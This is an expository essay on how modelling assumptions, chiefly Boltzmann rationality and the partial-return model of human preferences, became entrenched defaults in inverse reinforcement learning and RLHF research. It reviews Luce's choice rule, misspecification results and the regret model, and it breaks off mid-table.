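# How convenient modelling assumptions become entrenched in machine learning research

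## What a modelling assumption is and when it counts as entrenched

A modelling assumption is a simplified statement about people, data or a system that a method needs in order to draw conclusions. Machine learning programs work out rules from data, but data alone do not determine a rule. The designers of a spam filter, for example, assume that next month's mail will look like last month's, and anyone who wants a program to learn from people's choices has to assume something about how people choose.

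Researchers mostly know that their modelling assumptions are not literally true. They choose them because they keep the algebra short or because software for them already exists, and many work well enough. But researchers can also keep reusing an assumption long after anyone has argued for it. This matters in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Much of that work infers what people want from what they do, so its conclusions depend on how accurately it models the link between the two.

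### Why a method has to assume something

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives the example of a person who eats a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and guesses beforehand whether it will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls were. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible guessing rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. If all eight histories have equal weight, every rule is therefore wrong half the time on average, the same as a coin toss. Expecting a run of good bowls to continue works better than expecting it to end only if some histories are more likely than others.

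Sterkenburg and Grünwald dispute, with good reason, the conclusion some readers have drawn from results like this, that no learning method has any justification. Giving every history equal weight amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They conclude, more narrowly, that a procedure that takes in only data must have some bias built into it. Many standard methods also take in an explicit model, and theorists can prove that such a method does well relative to whatever model it receives. The proof does not establish whether the model fits the world.

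The difficulty is worse when learning a preference, because nobody can observe a preference directly. Suppose a diner can have soup or curry and takes the soup. She prefers soup if she picks what she likes, but curry if she has a habit of picking what she dislikes. If she would have ordered the soup whatever her tastes were, her order is no evidence of them. Observing a thousand more dinners would not help, because each of these explanations can fit every order equally well.

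*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a "planner". The reward function assigns each situation or action a number for how good it is. The planner is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including mistakes and biases. The paper proves that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is short because a planner can be defined to produce the behaviour regardless of the reward.

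Most of the paper shows that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem. Some of the simplest explanations of any behaviour are useless, such as a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that ignores it, or a reward of 1 for whatever the person does. Worse, every sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans perversely, because flipping the signs of both the reward and the planner takes almost no extra description. These simplicity results hold for a "reasonable" programming language, which the paper acknowledges nobody has defined precisely. The paper concludes that a method for learning human preferences needs some assumption about people that observation cannot supply.

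### Learning a reward from behaviour or from judgements

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and trains a policy, a rule for what an agent does in each situation, to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. It can be useful when a task is easier to demonstrate than to put into a formula.

IRL needs a model of how rewards produce behaviour, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the behavioural model. It has the same role as the planner in the soup example. They report that most IRL algorithms use one of three behavioural models. In the simplest, the person always acts optimally. Under Boltzmann rationality, she chooses better actions more often. Under causal entropy maximisation, she seeks reward while keeping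 her actions as random as she can. All three describe some form of optimal behaviour, usually with noise added. Some mismatch between the model and real behaviour is almost certain, because describing the true relation between what people want and what they do would mean answering many of the main questions of psychology.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the data. It doesn't always ruin the result. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) examines when an algorithm that assumes the wrong function from a person's rewards to their behaviour still learns a reward close enough to the true one. A small error in the model of behaviour might produce either a small or a huge error in the learned reward.

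What a method is trying to learn is identifiable if unlimited data from the model would be enough to recover it. Identifiability can fail even when the model is exactly right. If a perfectly rational agent's rewards all doubled, its best actions would stay the same, so no amount of observation could distinguish the two reward functions. This ambiguity is harmless because both functions rank everything alike. Other ambiguities do damage only when the learned reward is used in a new environment. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard behavioural models, the remaining ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the algorithm learned the reward, but that these models cannot guarantee safe transfer to a new one.

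People cannot demonstrate everything they would recognise as good. For such tasks researchers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on a reward learned from people's judgements, usually comparisons of two outputs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set it up as a loop for Atari games and simulated robots:

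1. The current policy acts and produces recordings of behaviour.
2. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and marks which is better, or that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them.
3. A neural network adjusts its parameters to predict these answers, and the policy then trains on the rewards that the network predicts.

The network in the last step is the reward model. It stands in for the person almost all the time, since people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Chatbot developers later used the same scheme with two written answers instead of two clips.

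### Luce's choice rule

IRL and RLHF both need a formula that leads from rewards to choices, and the usual one goes back to the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who published it in the late 1950s. Luce's choice rule gives each option a positive weight v. The probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the sum of all the options' weights:

P(i) = v_i / Σ_j v_j

Luce derived the rule from an axiom about menus, which *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) restates. The probability of choosing soup from the full menu must equal the probability of choosing, from that full menu, any dish on a shorter list that includes soup, times the probability of choosing soup when only the shorter list is offered. Equivalently, the odds of choosing one dish over another do not depend on what else is on the menu. This property drew objections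 early on.

Any positive number is e raised to some power, so one can rewrite the weights as exponentials without changing anything:

P(i) = exp(βu_i) / Σ_j exp(βu_j)

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, describe this step from Luce's rule to the exponential version, which they call the Luce-Shepard rule. Here u_i is the reward of option i, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how reliably a person picks the better option. Rewriting the rule in exponential form adds no assumption, but reading the exponent as the reward adds one that Luce's axiom does not imply. It assumes that each extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of choosing an option by the same factor, e^β, whether the options are very good or very bad.

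If soup has reward 1 and curry has reward 0, the probability of choosing soup at β = 1 is e / (e + 1), or 2.718 / 3.718, which is about 0.73. At β = 5 it is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 1), or 148.4 / 149.4, which is about 0.993. A diner with β = 1 therefore orders curry roughly 27 times in 100, and a diner with β = 5 orders it less than once in 100. At β = 0 the two dishes are equally likely, and as β grows without limit the probability of soup approaches 1. Adding a salad with reward 0 to the menu lowers the probability of soup at β = 1 to 0.58 and gives curry and salad 0.21 each. Soup is still 2.7 times as likely as curry, as the axiom requires.

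A learning method runs this calculation backwards. Suppose a diner chose soup on 73 evenings out of 100. If β is 1, the soup must be about 1 unit better than the curry. If β is 5, the same choices imply a difference of about 0.2. If β is −1, as for the perverse diner from before, they imply that she likes the curry better. The formula contains only β times the difference in reward, so these choices cannot determine β and the difference separately, and the researcher has to fix one of them in advance.

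Boltzmann rationality is the exponential rule used as a model of human behaviour, and it is named after a formula of the same form in physics. The options may be single actions or whole courses of action. In Skalse and Abate's definition, which uses single actions, u_i is the total future reward the person can expect if she takes that action and behaves optimally from then on, with later rewards counting somewhat less. This model assumes a lot about a diner or a driver. It assumes she behaves as if she knew how good every option is but makes random mistakes, with worse mistakes less likely.

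The Bradley-Terry model is the same rule with two options. Divide the top and bottom of the formula by exp(βu_i), and the probability that i beats j becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_i − u_j)))

The log-odds that option i beats option j, meaning the logarithm of its probability of winning divided by its probability of losing, are then β(u_i − u_j). If β is absorbed into the scores, this is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds equal the difference between the two scores. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) likewise treats a comparison as a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, where β measures how rational the person is.

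The two-option model is older than Luce's rule. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928 and notes that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. The paper collects about two dozen ways of arriving at the model, from axioms about consistent odds to sudden-death play-offs and the game of conkers. These derivations show that the model is natural and convenient, but none of them measures how people compare two things, so having so many can easily make the model look better supported than it is.

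Christiano and colleagues note that their formula follows the Bradley-Terry model and is a special case of the Luce-Shepard rule, with a clip's summed predicted reward as its score. The usual methods of learning from demonstrations and from comparisons therefore share one assumption about people.

### Idealisations and defaults

A false assumption is not necessarily a bad one. Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion into a theory. A physicist who leaves air resistance out of a pendulum's equation knows what she has dropped and could put it back. Philosophers disagree about how much must be put back for an idealisation to be justified. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) argue that the standard account is too strict, though on their view physicists still check idealised models against more realistic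 ones, in looser ways.

Luce's axiom began as an idealisation in this sense. According to an appreciation of his work in Decision Science News, he wanted a simple theory with surprising consequences, so that a failed prediction would show which part needed more work. He never offered the axiom as the correct theory of choice. In a 1977 passage that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote, he gave another reason for its survival, which was its strength "as a canon of probabilistic rationality". A canon of rationality is a standard for how a consistent chooser ought to behave, not evidence that diners, or people paid to compare video clips, behave that way.

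Christiano and colleagues are also fairly open about their simplifications in the 2017 RLHF paper. The plain formula implies that a person almost never errs when one clip is far better than the other. They thought this was wrong because raters make some errors however easy the comparison, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This caps the predicted probability of any preference at 95% and lowers the 0.993 from the soup example to 0.944. In a footnote, they add that their formula treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that other choices would have been reasonable. When a researcher copies the formula without these remarks, the idealisation becomes a default, even though the mathematics is unchanged.

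An assumption is entrenched when researchers use it by default, without argument or test, and when it would be hard to replace because other work builds on it. A default setting that anyone could change in an afternoon is not entrenched, and neither is an assumption that other work depends on but that researchers keep testing. An entrenched assumption need not be false or harmful.

For each case, we ask where the assumption came from, what it was first for, what made it convenient, how it spread, when someone first tested it, and what the result was.

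An older case from statistics shows that the answers can differ. In *On the history and use of some standard statistical models*, Lehmann (2008) traces the assumption that variation in data follows a normal distribution. Laplace and Gauss established it in the early nineteenth century as the model for errors of physical measurement, above all in astronomy, and their successors tested it there. In his 1891 textbook, Emanuel Czuber spent 14 pages comparing it with real observations, including seven data sets from astronomy and geodesy, and found the agreement satisfactory.

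In 1925 Ronald Fisher built powerful methods for small samples on the same assumption and applied them to biology and agriculture. There the variation came from trees and plots of land as well as from instruments, so the astronomers' evidence no longer applied. Fisher's book barely mentioned the assumption. His friend William Gosset complained that the worked examples had "not one word" on it, and an economist named Tolley took the formulas to hold for data of any shape. George Snedecor's simpler 1937 textbook, which sold 237,000 copies over seven editions, also contained almost nothing about the assumption.

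Egon Pearson raised the problem of non-normal data in a 1929 review and then studied it with simulations. Fisher replied that he had never known imperfect normality to cause difficulty in biological work. Each was partly right. In a 1959 chapter on the subject, Henry Scheffé concluded that departures from normality do little harm to inferences about averages but are dangerous for inferences about variances. The assumption of normality had passed its tests in astronomy, but it was not safe for everything Fisher used it for. The date when an assumption was first tested therefore means little unless we also know what use it was tested for.

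## The assumption that people choose in proportion to exponentiated reward

The exponential choice rule originally described choices among a few separate options, such as dishes on a menu. Machine learning researchers later applied it to drivers' routes and robot movements, and eventually to nearly everything a person might do in front of a robot. An objection that an economist raised in 1960 applies even more strongly to these newer uses.

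### From psychology to inverse reinforcement learning

Luce's 1959 book allowed any positive weights. Roger Shepard had used exponential weights in 1957, in a study of how readily people mistake one stimulus for another, which is why the exponential version is named after both men. Neither psychologist was writing about people who pursue a goal over many steps.

The first IRL algorithms, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000, did not use the rule because they assumed that the demonstrator acted optimally. Under that assumption, a single wrong turn by a driver rules out every reward function under which the turn was a mistake, including the true one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) describes how several groups then adopted the Boltzmann distribution at about the same time, for different reasons.

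In their 2007 paper on Bayesian IRL, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir wanted a probability for every candidate reward function instead of a single best guess. To get one from Bayes' rule, they had to specify how likely each observed action would be under each candidate. They multiplied the action's long-run value by a constant that expresses confidence in the expert, and made the likelihood proportional to the exponential of the result. They reasoned informally that a competent expert is more likely to take an action the more valuable it is. Many other increasing functions would fit this reasoning equally well.

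Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived the same exponential form in 2008 from a more principled argument. Suppose a driver's recorded trips are 60% motorway on average. Many probability distributions over routes have that average. They chose the one with the most entropy, the most random one that matches the record, because any other would assume a preference that the record doesn't support. In that distribution, a route's probability grows exponentially with its reward. Ziebart's 2010 version, maximum causal entropy, handles settings where chance affects the outcome of each action.

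This argument concerns how an analyst should fill the gaps in her knowledge, and it does not depend on what drivers are like. Ziebart and colleagues also tested the method on GPS records from taxi drivers, where it predicted routes better than the alternatives they compared it with. This is evidence that the method predicts routes well, but it could still be wrong about what the drivers wanted.

The formula also made the computation manageable. Rewards can be positive or negative, and the exponential turns them into valid probabilities. The logarithm of a choice's probability is its reward (times β) minus a term that depends on all the alternatives, so a computer can improve its estimate of the reward in small steps. That term is hard to compute when there are many alternatives. A robot arm, for example, has infinitely many possible movements, so researchers usually approximate the term by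 sampling some of them.

### One formula for every kind of feedback

In 2020 Jeon and colleagues extended the formula to almost any behaviour that might reveal what a person wants. Their method requires a researcher to specify the options the person chose from, even if nobody listed them, and to translate each one into robot behaviour, because the reward is defined only for such behaviour.

Someone who switches a robot off, for example, could have left it running. This is treated as a choice between two paths: the one the robot was about to take, and the same path up to that moment followed by standing still. An instruction to avoid a rug represents all the paths that stay off the rug. A clean carpet is also evidence of a choice, because it suggests that people who could have walked across it went round. Jeon and colleagues fitted nine existing kinds of feedback into this form, although they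 had to modify the original methods slightly for the off switch, for reward and punishment, and for the state of the room.

The assumption helps by making different kinds of evidence comparable. If each piece of feedback depends only on the reward, a robot can multiply the probabilities of a demonstration, two corrections and a shutdown to get a single estimate of the reward. It can also calculate in advance which kind of question would be most informative.

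Jeon and colleagues noted that the formula was widespread in psychology, economics and AI, and justified it with another maximum-entropy derivation. Suppose all we know about a person is that her choices come, on average, within ε of the best available reward. The most random choice rule that fits this description is the Boltzmann rule, and a larger ε gives a smaller β. Like Ziebart's argument, this derivation starts from what the analyst knows, not from observations of people choosing. The paper does warn that if the model of the person is misspecified, a robot could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

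The formula has one free parameter, β, which sets how random a person's choices are, and researchers paid it little attention. According to Ghosal and colleagues, Christiano and colleagues and several others left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. Ramachandran and Amir, and later Jeon and colleagues, used one fixed value for every kind of feedback, and such values were often rules of thumb. But steering a robot arm through a demonstration is much harder than picking the better of two videos, so the same person should look much more random when steering the arm.

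### Debreu's objection

Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection when he reviewed Luce's book in 1960. Suppose a listener picks a Debussy recording over a Beethoven recording three times in five. She then gets a third option, a recording of the same Beethoven symphony under a different conductor, which she likes exactly as much as the first. Luce's rule gives the three recordings weights of 3, 2 and 2, so Debussy's share falls from 3/5 to 3/7. It is hard to believe that anyone would now usually pick Beethoven when her taste has not changed.

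A robot that predicts where people will walk has the same problem. Suppose a person can pass a table on the left or on the right, and both routes have reward r. The model gives each a probability of e^r / (2e^r), or one half. Now suppose the designer lists two routes on the right, a few centimetres apart. Each of the three routes now has a probability of one third, so the model predicts that two thirds of people will go right. If the designer had listed 99 routes on the right, the model would predict that 99% of people would go right.

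A menu has a finite number of dishes, but there are infinitely many possible routes, because another route always fits between any two. The model's prediction therefore depends on how the designer happened to list or sample the routes.

Bobu and colleagues built their replacement, LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), around this objection. Researchers had been grouping similar options for decades, including Moshe Ben-Akiva in 1973 for passenger travel, but Bobu and colleagues wanted a rule for options that shade into one another. LESS divides each route's exponential weight by a measure of how many similar routes surround it:

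P(route) ∝ exp(reward of the route) / (total similarity of the route to all routes)

For the table, the totals are about 1 for the left-hand route and 2 for each route on the right. The weights are then in the proportion 1 to ½ to ½, so the probability of the left-hand route returns to one half.

They tested both models on 80 people recruited online, and excluded three who failed an attention check. Everyone saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and picked a path to the goal. One group had one good path on each side, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group, of 37 people, had two more equally short paths on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of the second group would go left and LESS predicts 47.5%, while the actual figure was 41%.

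That is about 15 people, where the Boltzmann model predicts 9 and LESS 18. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction, though a test on 37 people could easily miss a moderate error. People seem to have treated the three right-hand paths almost, but perhaps not quite, as a single option.

It is less clear whether LESS helps a robot infer what people want. In simulations, each model recovered the reward better when it had also generated the demonstrations, as expected. Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. Nobody knows the true reward in such a task, so they measured how much the inferred reward changed when the algorithm sampled a different set of alternative movements. With one demonstration of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave steadier estimates than the Boltzmann model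 when the algorithm sampled 10, 30 or 100 movements, but the difference was not significant with 300 or 1,000. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was steadier. They suspect that a few unusual demonstrations dominate the Boltzmann estimate, which would make it consistent but not necessarily accurate.

The robot can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she never notices the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes she saw the cheaper ones too infers that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

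In their simulations on small grids, random errors of this kind usually did no harm, and the median loss was zero for every type of error they tried. They also prove that the losses cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either list of options and neither list is more likely to be the robot's. But some errors caused large losses. In one example, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, so she demonstrated a long path that touched lava. The robot treated a path that avoided the lava as one she had considered and rejected, so it learned a badly wrong reward. The losses were worst when the best option was missing from the person's list and each list contained options that the other lacked.

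### How much harm a wrong model does

While Freedman and colleagues varied the options people choose from, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, varied how people choose. Planning algorithms usually calculate the value of a situation with the Bellman equation, which adds the reward for the best next action to the discounted value of the situation it leads to. They changed one part of this equation at a time. For example, ignoring rewards beyond a certain point produces a myopic person, and inflating the chances of good outcomes produces an optimist. They simulated eight such departures from perfect rationality, including Boltzmann noise, in 20 random environments with ten states and two actions each. An algorithm was then given up to 30 steps of behaviour and had to identify the true reward among 64 candidates.

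When the algorithm knew which bias the person had, seven of the eight biases could, at some strength, let it infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. A driving simulation shows why. A rational driver merges the same way whether she cares a lot or a little about speed, so her merging reveals nothing about how much she cares. A short-sighted driver swerves out to overtake only if she cares a lot. With four possible rewards, there were 1.39 nats of information to gain. Observing a simulated driver who planned seven steps ahead provided 0.004 nats, and observing one who planned three steps ahead provided 0.70.

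When the algorithm wrongly assumed Boltzmann behaviour, however, the mistake did far more harm than the biases themselves, and the algorithm could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one grid, a myopic person walks to a nearby reward because she does not look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. Under the Boltzmann model, the only explanation is that the distant reward is not much larger. In many cases, an algorithm that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann behaviour.

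The simulated people each had one known bias, whereas real people have several at once. Chan and colleagues also fixed β at 10 in the mistaken model. A high β makes the algorithm treat nearly every action as deliberate, so some of the damage may have come from the high β rather than the exponential shape.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that even a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the learned reward. Their result covers any task with continuous actions, such as steering. For any model, set of recorded actions and tolerance, there is a possible person who deviates from the model by less than that tolerance in every situation, but whose recorded actions lead to a reward estimate that is off by more than 70% of the widest gap between any two candidate rewards. The error can be arbitrarily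 large if the range of candidate rewards is unlimited.

Hong and colleagues' proof uses an example in which the person's bias falls exactly where the data are. She overvalues a small set of actions around the single recorded one, and only if her true reward lies in a narrow range. The set is too small to change her overall behaviour much, but it contains all the data. There is no reason to expect real biases to line up with the data in this way, and they consider the case unlikely in practice.

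Hong and colleagues also prove a reassuring result under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate must never make her switch to vanilla. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the average gap between the person's behaviour and the model's. The constant c measures how sharply an action's log-probability curves as the reward changes, and the guarantee is weak when c is small. They also found a simple navigation task that violates the condition, even though the condition seems mild.

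They simulated several biases in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and found that small errors in the model came with small errors in the inferred reward. They also collected games from ten people, trained a program to imitate them, and moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards the imitation. The reward error fell as the model improved. These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly gentle, because the unknown reward in Lunar Lander was a single number, the position of the pad, and each improved model was a blend that contained more of the right answer.

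Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked exactly which departures from each standard model's assumptions are tolerable, given unlimited data. Their weaker criterion requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and their stricter one requires it to rank all policies correctly.

| Assumed model | Right best policies if the person | Right ranking of all policies if the person |
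|---|---|---|
| Optimality | takes exactly the optimal actions | (no guarantee, even if the model is right) |
| Boltzmann | takes the best actions most often | follows the Boltzmann rule, with any β |
| Causal entropy | (some cases that have no simple description) | maximises causal entropy, with any weight on randomness |

By these standards the Boltzmann model is much safer than the optimality model it replaced. A person can be far from Boltzmann-rational and still reveal what is best, as long as she chooses the best action in each situation more often than any other. This condition fails if a bias regularly makes her choose the wrong action, as myopia can.

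The table also assumes that the algorithm has accurate information about how the environment works and how steeply the person discounts later rewards. Skalse and Abate presumed in their 2022 paper that a nearly correct discount rate would lead to a nearly correct reward, but their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proves that this is not guaranteed.

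A small error in the assumed discount factor can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. Suppose we take any reward function and add a bonus of 90 for entering a corridor that takes one step to cross and a penalty of 100 for leaving it. An algorithm that assumes each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.9 values the penalty at 90 on entry. The bonus and the penalty cancel, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the altered reward function from the original and may return either. If the person's true discount factor is 0.91, the penalty is equivalent to 91 on entry, and she has a net loss of 1. If we multiply both amounts by a million, they still cancel for the algorithm, but her net loss becomes a million.

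Skalse and Abate measure the error on a scale where 0 means two rewards rank all policies identically and 0.5 means they are almost unrelated. No standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5 if it is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about how actions change the environment. But a wrong β does no harm in this setting if the person is Boltzmann-rational.

Hong and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result, that the gap in behaviour, and with it the limit on the reward error, grows only in proportion to the error in the discount rate. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward, whereas Skalse and Abate allow the reward to be any function.

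Skalse and Abate also rightly object to measuring error by the squared distance between rewards, since two rewards can be very close by that measure and still rank every policy in opposite order. But their theorems describe worst cases, and they acknowledge that restricting the candidate rewards could avoid some of them. The danger of using a wrong model of the person therefore depends heavily on how much the designer already knows about the reward. If only a few weights are unknown, a roughly correct model may be enough. A designer who uses a neural network that can represent almost any reward has much less protection against errors in the model.

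### Fitting β to the person

Researchers can use the Boltzmann rule without believing it literally. If β can vary, a low value can represent many kinds of bad decision. Choices alone reveal only β multiplied by the reward, so Ghosal and colleagues measured β separately by asking for feedback on practice tasks whose reward they had specified. They then compared the fitted β with the usual default of 1 on small navigation grids.

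The fitted β helped with simulated people who were myopic or who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It did not help with optimists, because their best-fitting β changed from one reward to another and a value from the practice tasks did not carry over. Even where fitting helped, the fitted model often did much worse than one given the person's actual bias. A lower β reduces how much the algorithm infers from a person's mistakes, but contains no information about how to correct them.

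When β is uncertain, Ghosal and colleagues recommend guessing low. Suppose a diner likes soup better than curry by 1 unit but orders curry one evening. Given her true tastes, that order is about 40 times less likely at β = 5 than at β = 1, so a robot that assumes β = 5 and has few observations could easily conclude that she prefers curry. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's finding that a wrong β is harmless. They assume unlimited data, in which case a wrong β only changes the scale of the learned reward, whereas Ghosal and colleagues' algorithm had five pieces of feedback.

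Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls and answered easy comparisons. Fitting β improved what the algorithm learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the algorithm could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people on one simple task are not much evidence, but the result suggests that some of the harm attributed to the Boltzmann rule comes from setting β carelessly. They caution against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann-rational.

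### Deriving the formula from axioms

In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) defends the formula on different grounds, deriving it from principles about how an agent ought to choose. Pitis argues that reinforcement learning researchers had made it their default model of random choice without such a derivation.

Its first step fills the gap between Luce's axiom and the exponential of the reward. Pitis assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on the menu. Write ψ(d) for the odds when the difference is d. The odds of soup over curry, multiplied by the odds of curry over salad, must equal the odds of soup over salad, so

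ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂)

If better options are always more likely to be chosen, the only functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, ψ(d) = e^(βd) with β above zero. Luce's book contains the same argument. Pitis then adds an axiom that ties an option's probability to how much value the menu would lose if that option were removed. The bonus for randomness that many reinforcement learning algorithms add to their rewards follows from this.

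Pitis says explicitly that the axioms prescribe how an agent should choose and do not describe how people do. The paper also gives a modern version of Debreu's objection. Suppose a language model chooses among 11 equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The Boltzmann rule gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the other response 9%. Pitis recommends the nested logit model, which the economist Daniel McFadden published in 1978, as a remedy. This model first groups similar options and then applies the rule within each group.

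Pitis lists six earlier derivations of the formula, from assumptions as different as noisy perception and the cost of paying attention, and takes their agreement as a sign of its importance. Their agreement is a good reason to consider the formula when designing an agent, but as evidence about people it has the same weakness as the many derivations of the Bradley-Terry model. A derivation applies to people only if they satisfy its axioms, and the people in Bobu and colleagues' grid study apparently did not, because adding paths on the right reduced choices of the left by less than the axiom requires. Skalse and Abate cite more direct evidence from a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues, which found that human data differ observably from data generated with the standard models.

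Pitis's proof also requires at least three options. With only two, any rule that gives an option better odds when its advantage is larger satisfies the axiom about menus, so the exponential is one of many possibilities. RLHF typically asks people to compare two outputs, so the derivation does not cover one of the formula's most important uses. Researchers can test whether the formula fits such comparisons using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The axioms also do not determine what number belongs in the exponent when the options are clips of behaviour. Researchers usually use the partial return, which is the sum of the rewards within the clip.

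## The assumption that people judge a clip by adding up its rewards

Under the partial-return model, a person who compares two clips of behaviour tends to prefer the one with the higher total reward. Events before or after a clip don't affect the preference. Luce's rule doesn't specify how to score a clip, so this assumption needs separate evidence.

### How the assumption spread

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for every step, but the raters in the 2017 RLHF experiments judged whole clips. Christiano and colleagues connected the two by adding up the predicted rewards of a clip's steps. The sum takes little computation because it needs only the clip and the current reward estimate. A rule that also counted what would happen after the clip would need a forecast of future reward, which changes whenever the reward estimate changes.

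The raters' instructions fit the formula. Christiano and colleagues told raters to choose the clip in which better things happened and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". For Atari games, they added that it did not matter how the agent had got into its situation, for example whether it had more lives left.

Even so, some raters apparently looked ahead. The aim in Enduro, a racing game, is to pass other cars, but raters tended to reward any progress towards passing one. The agent that learned from them did better than a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score, which Christiano and colleagues attribute to the extra guidance in the raters' answers. This also hints that the raters were not simply adding up points.

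Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues made the first serious challenge five years later, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They report that nearly all recent work on learning rewards from comparisons of clips assumed partial return, citing twelve examples from 2017 to 2022. The examples range from robotics and Atari games to language models, including the chatbots Sparrow and ChatGPT. They also include *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for comparing preference-learning algorithms, which adopted the 2017 formula as its model of the rater. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, August 2026) still described partial return as the assumption behind most of the literature.

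### The regret model

Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash swerves away and only scrapes the wall. The first clip contains no penalty and the second contains a small one, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first. Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers prefer the second, and they are probably right.

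They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results, the formula is

regret(clip) = V(start) − [rewards in the clip + V(end)]

Here V is the value of a situation, the total reward an agent would collect from there on if it always acted optimally. A clip of perfect decisions has a regret of 0, and every mistake increases the regret. The model keeps the exponential rule but uses a clip's negative regret as its score.

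Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, and both clips start five steps away, where V is −5. In clip A the van takes two steps towards the goal and ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In clip B it takes two steps away from the goal and ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The rewards in each clip add up to −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. With β at 1, the regret model predicts that about 98% of people will prefer clip A.

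When chance affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues use a version that compares the average result of each action with that of the best action, so luck does not count. Under this version, people should disapprove of buying a lottery ticket even when they see it win. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how the researcher asks.

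A more basic difficulty is that people can recognise mistakes only if they know roughly what the best decisions are, and Assmus and colleagues object that a rater may not. In their own model, she adds the reward in the clip to a rough forecast of how the agent she is watching will do afterwards. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses a similar model, published by Marklund and Van Roy in 2024, in which a person adds the reward they anticipate from the clip's final situation. These rival models differ in how people look ahead, but in all of them a person's judgement depends on where the clip ends.

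### What unlimited comparisons cannot reveal

Knox and colleagues also asked what an algorithm could learn from people who followed each model perfectly. They prove that the regret model is identifiable, meaning that unlimited comparisons are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The proof relies on the fact that only faultless clips have a regret of 0. These clips come top in every comparison, and together they show which actions are best in each situation.

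Partial return has no such guarantee. In one counterexample, an agent can play safe and get 0, or gamble with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. Suppose that each clip shows one action and its result, and that raters always choose the clip with the better score.

| Prize | Average result of gambling | Best action | Ranking of clips by partial return | Ranking of clips by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
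| 11 | +0.5 | gamble | win, safe, loss | win and loss tied, then safe |
| 9 | −0.5 | play safe | win, safe, loss | safe, then win and loss tied |

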